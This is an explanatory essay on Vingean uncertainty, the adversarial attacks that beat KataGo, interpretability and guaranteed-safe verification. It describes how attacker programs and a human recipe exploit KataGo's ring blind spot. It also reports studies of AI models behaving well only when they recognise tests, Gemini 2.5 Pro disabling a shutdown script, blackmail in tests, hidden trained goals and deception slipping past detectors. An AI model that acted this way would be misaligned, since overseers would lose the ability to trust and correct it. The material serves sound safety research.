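Deep Blue chooses moves by how good they are, while RandomBlue draws them at random from your forecasts of Deep Blue's play. If your forecasts gave the winning move a 50% chance at each of 40 choices, RandomBlue would get them all right about once in a trillion games. At 90%, it would do so in about 1.5% of games.

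RandomBlue plays worse than Deep Blue only because you can't calculate far enough. If you could, you would put all the probability on the winning move, and RandomBlue would play as well as Deep Blue.

If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably a mistake and you can expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes one, you have probably missed something. The commentators who first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake reacted as if RandomBlue had played it.

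Knowing who is playing can matter more for predicting the result than knowing the position. The Korea Times reports that Shin's two-stone handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game against KataGo. He had the same handicap in the first game, which he lost. Shin is weaker than the program, and the estimate applies to games between players about as strong as it is.

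Vingean uncertainty seems to offer a way to rely on a program without following its play. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it chose moves by how likely they were to win, and that it searched effectively. A program's record adds support, but it is only evidence of how the program does against the kinds of opponents it has faced. ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. That result is compatible with losing up to about 14% of games to players like these, and it is almost no evidence of how the program would do against an opponent who plays in a completely different way.

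### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built such an opponent. Their attacking program could only make legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attacker had no access to its parameters. The training resembled KataGo's own, with three main changes:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't simply come to imitate KataGo.
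- When the attacker's search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it took the replies from KataGo's network.
- The attacker started with random parameters against an early, weak KataGo that didn't search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later network or allowed KataGo more search.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left a few doomed stones in KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo's network passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules the researchers used, empty points that border both colours belong to nobody, so the attacker's corner was enough to win. Two people would have agreed to remove the doomed stones before scoring, and some Go players doubted that the attack exposed a real weakness. The researchers easily fixed the problem by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next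 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the corrected version. This took about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo, and the new attacker used only 600 playouts a move. It also beat the uncorrected KataGo:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

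Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 playouts is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million playouts take over an hour a move even on expensive home computers. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but the attacker almost certainly still wins more often than not.

The attacker is a very weak Go player. Ordinary amateurs beat it, including one of its makers, who calls himself a weak amateur. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. If the attacker had also beaten the amateurs, it might simply have been a stronger program than KataGo.

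The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses one move before the capture, when nothing can save the stones.

Someone who trusted KataGo the way Arbital describes would see it play elsewhere while the attacker closed in on the ring, and wrongly assume it had seen something they had missed. KataGo still chooses the moves it rates most likely to win, but its ratings are badly wrong in this kind of position. Millions of games of self-play hadn't corrected the error. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks large rings that aren't already safe arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. When one did arise, the opponent was a copy with the same blind spot, so it had little reason to attack.

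People hadn't exploited the weakness either, as far as Wang and colleagues know, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without any training against them, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The best human players would struggle to win 1%, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

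### How people learned the trick

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explanation of the work, turns it into a recipe:

1. Make a small group inside the opponent's territory, with just enough space to survive.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the surrounding stones in turn.
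3. Fill the empty points next to the program's ring, one at a time, even if the race looks hopeless. The program will often play elsewhere.
4. Capture the ring.

Pelrine won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. Shin, playing normally, needed a two-stone handicap in his favour to beat KataGo. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, the Chinese program FineArt, and other programs.

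Commenters on the online explanation disagreed about whether people had really beaten KataGo, since a program had found the strategy using a lot of computation. Its author compared the human players to a chess player who prepares an opening with a computer and then wins alone at the board. The distinction hardly matters for the safety of a program in use, because a weakness that takes a lot of computation to find can be easy to exploit afterwards.

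### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they trained a new program from scratch, replacing KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, which lets distant points of the board exchange information directly. They then trained a new attacker against each result.

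| Repaired program | Playouts per move | New attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

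All five attackers still used rings, but the repairs made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the attacker in the second row won only 27% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 playouts. A separate attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81% of its games against 512 playouts but only 4% against 4,096.

Defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the nine-round contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. Each new KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones, but didn't learn to resist the next one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

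A repair can therefore look much better than it is if researchers test it only on old attacks. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the kind KataGo normally uses (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, what they call the attack probability fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they didn't train a new attacker against the combined network.

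KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announces "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no results for rings. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks comparable to those of 2024, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

### Understanding the flaw but not the policy

People understand this flaw fairly well, although nobody can explain KataGo's play as a whole. Wu gave a theory of its cause in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To tell whether a group is in danger, a network has to count the empty points next to it. In KataGo's older networks, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count is for each stone to add the empty points beside it to the total it receives from one neighbour, and pass the sum to the next.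 This works when the chain of stones doesn't form a loop. When it does, the totals can travel round the loop and include the same empty points again, so the network might count ten or fifteen for a group that has five, and treat the group as safe.

Some good evidence supports the theory. Across many positions, KataGo's mistake disappears when someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break it. Clear differences first appeared in a few channels at layer 26, and training on rings changed those channels in a similar way. This shows roughly where in the network the misjudgement arises, though not how.

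Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the theory but had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained can pass information straight across the board, yet it lost to ring attacks and misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards. So the older kind of network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that reason the way it does.

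People could exploit the flaw long before they knew its cause. Anyone who knows the method can predict that an unrepaired KataGo will often ignore the threat to its ring. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which doesn't apply here because a competent amateur is stronger than the program in these positions.

Knowing about rings gave people little help in predicting which attack would work next. The new attackers varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on another.

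Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that did not use rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts, well above the 64 at which they consider that network superhuman. It set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then had to recapture one. The rule against repeating a whole-board position made the recapture illegal, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead came back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The researchers can explain each step of the attack, but they found it by training another attacker.

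## The argument against plans that need a human to understand the acting policy

The researchers who trained the attacking programs knew exactly how the programs learned and what counted as a win, but they couldn't tell in advance which trick would work next. In Go, a surprise like this costs a game. A policy that controls money or medical treatment could do much more harm with one, so some safety researchers want a person to understand such a policy before it acts. The findings from chess and Go suggest an argument that this can't work:

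1. Some plans for safe AI need a person to understand the policy that acts in the world before it may act.
2. Even in a world as simple as a board game, policies good enough to be worth using exceed what a person can understand.
3. The real world is no simpler than Go.
4. So these plans must either fail or accept weaker policies.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in the first two steps. Nobody can predict every move of a policy that plays better than they do, but a plan that only needs a human to know a general fact about the policy doesn't require anyone to predict its moves.

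### What people have to know for each plan

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters and activations, what computation the network performs. The most ambitious aim is to understand a whole network. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called figuring out how models operate a task "of overriding importance" in an April 2025 essay. An online post, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, suggests that complete understanding might, for example, make us certain that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. The AI's honesty would be a general fact, because it has to hold in every situation, including those nobody has tested.

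The same post mentions *retargeting the search*. This plan assumes that a capable network contains a search process and an internal representation of the search's goal. Researchers would find that representation and replace it with a goal of their choice. They would need to understand only that part of the network's procedure.

Another plan is for people to study what the network has learned and then act themselves, without letting the network act. Safety researchers call this *microscope AI* because the network serves as an instrument for looking at the world. Been Kim, who worked on the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, argues for learning from networks in *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023). Kim thinks unexpected harm is likely to come from the things only machines know, so people should learn as many of them as they can.

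People can also approve each of the network's plans before it acts. Many coding assistants already ask the user before running a command. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed building approval into the agent, so that it always takes the action it expects a human overseer would rate highest if the overseer thought about it at length.

| Plan | What acts in the world | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the whole network | The network | A general fact, which they derive from its mechanism |
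| Retarget the search | The network, with a new goal | The part of the procedure that represents the goal |
| Learn from the network | People | Enough skill to act well by themselves |
| Approve each plan | The network, after a person agrees | A correct explanation of every plan, on request |

Plans in which people understand only the world model, and a machine checks the policy against it, need none of these.

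### Learning from the policy, or approving its moves

By definition, no unaided person plays as well as a superhuman policy. Optimists reply that nobody has yet had the right teaching. Daniel Filan, for example, bet that a professional could come to know everything a Go program knows. Kim offers the grandmasters' improvement after a short lesson as evidence, and adds that coaches of such players may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing.

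Teaching clearly helps, but in Go the gap was still about two stones after ten years. Study has closed it completely only where a short policy exists, as in Nim, or where the player can make many small mistakes and still win, as with queen against rook. If people act on what they have learned, the plan is safer because no superhuman policy acts, but the policy that does act is the weaker one of step 4.

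The loss from requiring a human to understand the acting policy will vary from task to task. A Go player has to keep everything in their head, whereas a chemist can write down a machine's discovery and use it without being able to repeat the work that led to it. Go is therefore a harsh test of plans with this requirement.

Having humans approve each move runs into a different problem. If a panel of professionals had been required to approve AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol, it might well have vetoed move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake. Vetoing every move the panel can't explain pulls the program down towards the panel's own level. But a panel that approved every move whose point it couldn't see would not be checking those moves, and it would have approved KataGo's moves while an attacker closed in on its ring of stones.

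Correct explanations would solve this if the panel could tell which ones were correct. Kim gives an example from her own field, where researchers often explained a network's decision about an image by highlighting the pixels that seemed to matter. In 2018, she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, and the highlighted images looked virtually the same. The explanations had looked convincing even though they depended little on what the network had learned.

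### Whether better tools can close the gap

Optimists also expect better tools. In TAG24's *How artificial intelligence "thinks" is a mystery* (2025), the Boston University professor Crovella points out that researchers can access every neuron in a network, unlike in a brain. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability tools, is confident that people can build the tools they need.

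The minimax program that plays perfect chess is a closed, deterministic system that can be inspected completely, yet nobody can follow its moves. Biologists don't completely understand any organism either. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* (2026) reports that Josh Batson of Anthropic describes his research on language models as "a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics. Recording every neuron doesn't guarantee that researchers can find the units that matter. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability pioneer who also works at Anthropic, has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

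By the end of 2025, some leading researchers had stopped trying to understand neural networks completely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the change. In 2023, early results with feature dictionaries raised hopes of a complete map of a network. Then different teams made different maps of the same AI, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

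In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". Feature dictionaries left persistent errors. Removing part of a network to see what it does gave unclear results, because other parts made up for the loss. Newer models also reason at length and use outside tools, which makes their computation far more complicated. The team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with enough time, but calls it one bet among several.

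Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, defended that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to a program that someone has fixed by changing settings at random, with no idea when it will fail again. He also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Gao and his colleagues now train models from scratch to be easier to read, and in these they explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels, often simply enough for a person to understand in a day. He concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding he can think of, and that full understanding "might not even be possible".

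One commenter on Gao's post argued that people can't understand the acting policy, even if they only have to answer one question at a time. To be sure of an answer, a person has to know that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Lin and colleagues' chess network, for example, hesitated over a mate in one largely because of a pawn that was irrelevant to the mate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tried to find out how large a network people can fully understand today. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain a network, a person has to calculate its accuracy from its structure, rather than just testing it on examples. ARC counts the bits of luck the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no check that had to come out one way adds one bit, and anything about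 the accuracy that is still surprising afterwards adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find it.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Yes, with about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

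For the smallest network, ARC could check each case separately. The number of cases grows exponentially with depth, so the list of checks would soon be far longer than the network. By this standard, the full game tree is correct but doesn't explain minimax either.

ARC worked out what several of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do, then used the same idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. ARC had found a better method than the trained network's without fully explaining that network. Readers who took up the problem later described more of it, and one seemed to be getting close to the calculation that ARC wants. This network may therefore be fully explained eventually, but modern language models have billions of parameters.

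In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in a network have one main meaning and that earlier tools were too crude to find it. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now puts the figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is near 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it good work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

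Nanda told colleagues the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He worries that readable neurons don't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is silly, but interstice makes a similar objection to Filan's challenge, arguing that every feature may be clear while no short rule describes how they combine.

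*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), rates ambitious interpretability high for robustness against a deceptive model and low for scalability. It rates pragmatic interpretability medium for robustness and high for scalability. The survey recommends the ambitious kind for long-term guarantees that harmful behaviour is absent, but results from ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Success is also hard to define because the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. According to TAG24, Amodei was optimistic in April 2025 that researchers would find the key to fully deciphering AI within two years, which now looks unlikely.

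### How much of the real world is like Go

The real world is at least as hard as Go in the sense that people play Go in it, so a policy that was optimal in every possible situation would have to play Go perfectly. Nobody needs such a policy, so what matters is the difficulty of the tasks people want to hand over.

In Go, the players know the rules, and all the difficulty lies in working out the consequences. In many real tasks, the main difficulty is missing knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs works better can't find out by thinking further ahead. Someone has to run a trial, and once the result is in, the best policy may fit in a sentence. In tasks like this, a policy that humans can understand may perform almost as well as the best one.

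This only helps if people can state the knowledge briefly. Recognising tens of thousands of kinds of object takes little lookahead but an enormous amount of detail about what things look like, which no one has managed to write down as rules. KataGo is also given an exact world model, whereas a policy for the real world usually depends on a learned one. People may then face both an unreadable policy and an unreadable world model.

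Opponents also make plans harder to check, since a winning move in Go has to work against every reply. Many engineering designs are easier to check because the forces on a bridge, for example, don't adapt to exploit errors in the engineer's calculations. Defending a computer network is more like Go, since attackers adapt. Having humans approve each plan therefore looks much more promising for designs than for contests.

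People often want only a good-enough policy, such as a slow but memorable method for solving a Rubik's cube. In a contest, though, whether a policy is good enough depends on the opponent. A warehouse can run on a readable schedule that is slightly inefficient, but a trader who uses a readable strategy against a better unreadable one may steadily lose money.

No single person needs to understand everything, either. A group can understand a large hand-written program, such as a game engine, that is too complex for any one member, because people built it from parts with separate jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that people will probably never interpret what happens inside these networks, for fundamental reasons. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* (2026) reports that he hopes instead to break the process by which an AI reaches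 its answers into parts that people can interpret. Some real tasks, like late endings in Go, will split up well, and others won't.

### Looking for danger instead of understanding everything

A safety plan may not need to explain the whole policy if the danger lies in a few recognisable features, such as a hidden goal or an intention to deceive. For example, someone checking whether an AI is lying doesn't need to know how it plays chess.

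*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues against aiming for complete understanding of a model, using Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The rate of misaligned behaviour in those tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and feature dictionaries, which had taken years of work, did no better than this simple method.

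*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two more examples. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation of one kind of behaviour led to a correct prediction, and nobody had to look inside the network.

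In each case, though, the researchers knew what they were looking for. KataGo's weakness with rings involved no deception or hidden goal. An obvious feature to monitor would have been KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, but that typically stayed high until it was too late.

Researchers can also monitor the wrong thing. Nanda's team imagines a lie detector that catches a model thinking "I should lie now" but misses real strategic deception. Something similar may have happened with Sonnet 4.5. Several changes to its activations stopped it from mentioning tests at all without increasing its rate of blackmail, though another change did increase it. A model that no longer mentions tests may still act on a suspicion that it is being tested.

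Using a detector in training makes this worse. If developers keep adjusting a model until the detector finds nothing, they may get a model in which the feature is harder to detect. A commenter on Gao's post thinks that this limits the usefulness of partial methods and that a deeper understanding might hold up better.

In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would still help, as long as other methods fill the gaps. This is a sensible aim for catching problems, but it can't show that a model has none. The missing concepts might be the dangerous ones, and a model that has learned to hide something will make those the hardest to find.

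### Knowing the search without knowing the plan

If retargeting the search worked perfectly, people would know how the system searches and what it searches for. They know both things about the minimax program but still can't tell what it will play.

Wang and colleagues wrote the goal for the first attacker they trained against KataGo, and the attacker met it by exploiting the scoring rules. The researchers could change KataGo and start again, but a policy that acts in the world might do irreversible damage before anyone can correct its goal.

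People who understand a search can also limit it, for instance by restricting how many steps ahead it looks. To make that safe, they would have to know how many steps harmful plans take, and a harmful plan can be shorter than the one they wanted. If the goal is an empty complaints inbox, deleting the messages takes fewer steps than fixing the product.

### What is left of the argument

| Kind of understanding | Is it out of reach for superhuman policies? | What this means for the plans |
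|---|---|---|
| Procedure | No, people already have it for KataGo | Retargeting a search may be possible, but people still won't know its plans |
| Prediction | Yes, for every move; no, for some kinds of behaviour | No plan in the list depends on predicting every move |
| Unaided play | Yes, by definition | If people act in the network's place, they accept a weaker policy |
| Explanation on request | It depends on how much a person has to check | Approval can work for some designs, but not for long contests |
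| General fact | Not in principle | Nobody has derived a safety guarantee by reading a large trained network |

The argument is strongest against having people learn from a network and then act without it, although they may lose little performance when the lesson is a fact they can write down. It succeeds against human approval only when the merits of the plan being approved depend on a long tree of replies or on many details.

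The argument doesn't prove that reverse-engineering a whole network must fail. A general fact can be true of a policy that nobody can follow. For example, an endgame table wins every won position. The obstacle is the practical record, since a network with 432 parameters was still too large for ARC to reverse-engineer fully in January 2026. The table's guarantee also came from the way a program built its entries, not from anyone reading them.

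## Checking a policy without understanding it

To trust an endgame table, a person needs to understand the rules of chess and the short program that checks each entry against the entries one move later, but not the table's moves. Some safety researchers want to rely on powerful AI systems in the same way. People would write and understand a world model and a *specification*, an exact statement of what a policy must or must not bring about. A procedure called a *verifier* would then establish that the policy meets the specification under that world model, even if the policy itself were as unreadable as KataGo's network.

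### Checking every attack on a chess program

A specification for a chess program might be that no opponent can checkmate it within five moves of the current position. Strong players could attack the program, and its developers could train it on the games it loses. But this covers only the attacks that somebody tries, and KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones went unnoticed through years of heavy use. A verifier can instead check every possible attack within the five moves.

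Suppose the program always plays the same move in the same position, so only the opponent has a choice. With 35 legal replies at each turn, a typical number in chess, five turns give 35^5 lines of play, or about 53 million. Without the program, someone checking whether any defence holds has to consider both sides' choices, which gives 35^10 lines.

| Opponent's moves | Lines if the policy is fixed | Lines if both sides are free |
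|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 42,875 | 1.8 billion |
| 5 | 53 million | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^30 |

Checking a policy takes far less computation than finding one, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of moves. At a million lines a second, a computer could check five moves in under a minute, but ten would take about 87 years.

A clever search can skip many of the lines in the last column. If it tried a sound defence first in every position, it would need only the 53 million, because one good answer to each attack is enough. The policy in effect supplies these answers, and the verifier can check them regardless of where they came from.

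The proof shows only that the program will not be checkmated within five moves from one position. The program could still lose its queen on move three or be checkmated on move six. The proof also applies only to the exact program the verifier checked. KataGo's search is slightly random, so a verifier would have to fix the random numbers or follow every move the program might choose.

If people couldn't write down the rules of chess exactly, a network could learn them from recorded games. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, so the network could become very accurate, and researchers could estimate its error rate on new positions. The verifier would then check the program against the learned rules. During a real game, a monitor could compare what happens with the network's predictions and stop the program the first time the two differ. This guarantee would be weaker than a proof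 from the true rules, but its assumptions would be easier to examine than those behind trusting a program because of its long record of wins.

### Guarantees that don't need the tree

In the subtraction game Scoring, a policy that always leaves a multiple of 4 wins however large the score is. A verifier can establish this by checking three replies: if the opponent subtracts 1, 2 or 3, the policy can subtract 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Each exchange therefore leaves a smaller multiple of 4, until the score reaches zero. The property "the policy leaves a multiple of 4" is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check, and whose existence guarantees that the policy wins.

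The distance to mate in an endgame table is also a certificate. A verifier only has to confirm, for each position, that the distance falls after the winner's move and after every possible reply. Even when mate is 549 moves away, the verifier looks one move ahead from each position. Engineers use the same idea to prove that a machine settles into a stable state. They find a quantity that falls at every step, called a *Lyapunov function*.

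Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, proposes training networks to supply certificates for systems where writing one by hand is hopeless, such as a network that controls a power grid. An AI does the difficult search, and a small trusted program checks the result. But a certificate must hold in every state. The checker can go through a finite table entry by entry, but a power grid has infinitely many states, so the checker has to handle whole regions of them at once. Some guarantees may also have no short certificate, and the exponential-time theorems make it unlikely that every won position in Go has one.

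### The parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

The general form of the approach comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, derived from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Where neither is possible, they accept an estimate of such a limit that converges on the correct value with more computing time.

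They think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4%. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety each way would give if it worked. The table shows a few entries from each ranking.

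| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The verdict of a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people want, in every situation |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

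If a computer can check a proof of correctness, people have to understand only the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. The policy can come from any kind of training, and the program may check either the policy itself or each of its outputs before anyone acts on it.

The paper's examples differ mainly in how hard the world model is to write. For an AI that translates old software into a safer programming language, the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security holes, and the world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the world model has to include pedestrians, other drivers and the weather. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a simpler backup system takes over under a more modest specification. For an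 AI that diagnoses diseases, the world model has to describe the human body.

### A world without a rulebook

Nobody knows the complete rules of the human body or a city, and a proof based on a false model guarantees nothing about the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets a specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A strong guarantee over many steps therefore requires an extremely accurate model.

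They would model people by listing everything a person might do, without saying how likely each action is. The rules of chess treat the opponent this way, which is why the five-move proof holds against all 53 million lines. But a car that had to stay safe whatever other drivers did could hardly move, so the modeller has to rule out some behaviour, and the guarantee then depends on people not behaving that way.

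Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing them down is useful, but it doesn't make a proof better than a test in every respect, because a test drive through a real city includes things that no modeller thought of.

Their most interesting reply concerns AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. They argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict what its actions will do, so a sufficiently accurate world model is possible.

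### Recovering a world model from an agent

A theorem now supports part of that reply. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as input, such as reaching a certain state or completing a sequence of steps. It must succeed almost as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to n steps.

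The method uses the agent's choices as bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot's grip slips when it lifts a cup.

1. They give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. In 100 lifts, the cup must slip at most k times, or it must slip more than k times. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first action.
2. A capable robot commits to the likelier one.
3. They repeat the question with different values of k until they find where the choice switches.
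4. If it switches at about k = 30, the grip slips about 30% of the time.

If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. Take an agent that handles goals of 101 steps and always succeeds at least 90% as often as the best, so δ is 0.1. An outcome with a probability of 50% then comes out right to within about 7.5 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, the error can be almost 0.5 points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the recovered model may show a rare accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such unlikely events, but a safety guarantee often depends on them.

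Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent can reveal nothing about how likely its actions' outcomes are if it pursues only immediate results.

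The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely, and it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The result is a list of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state. For a large world, that list would be too long for a person to read, as a full table of chess would be. KataGo pursues only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the rules of Go are public anyway.

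A model recovered from an agent may also be unreliable for checking that agent. If the agent deliberately failed at some goals, it would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, and its answers could produce a false model. Even an honest agent may be wrong about something, and the verifier would then make the same mistake and approve a plan that depends on it.

### Policies that exploit mistakes

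The formula (1 − ε)^n applies only if ε bounds the errors in the situations the policy brings about. Researchers usually measure errors in ordinary situations, but a policy optimised against a model tends to reach situations where the model's predictions are too favourable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe and fast, so the policy favours it, but forklifts that did not appear in the model's training data also use the shortcut.

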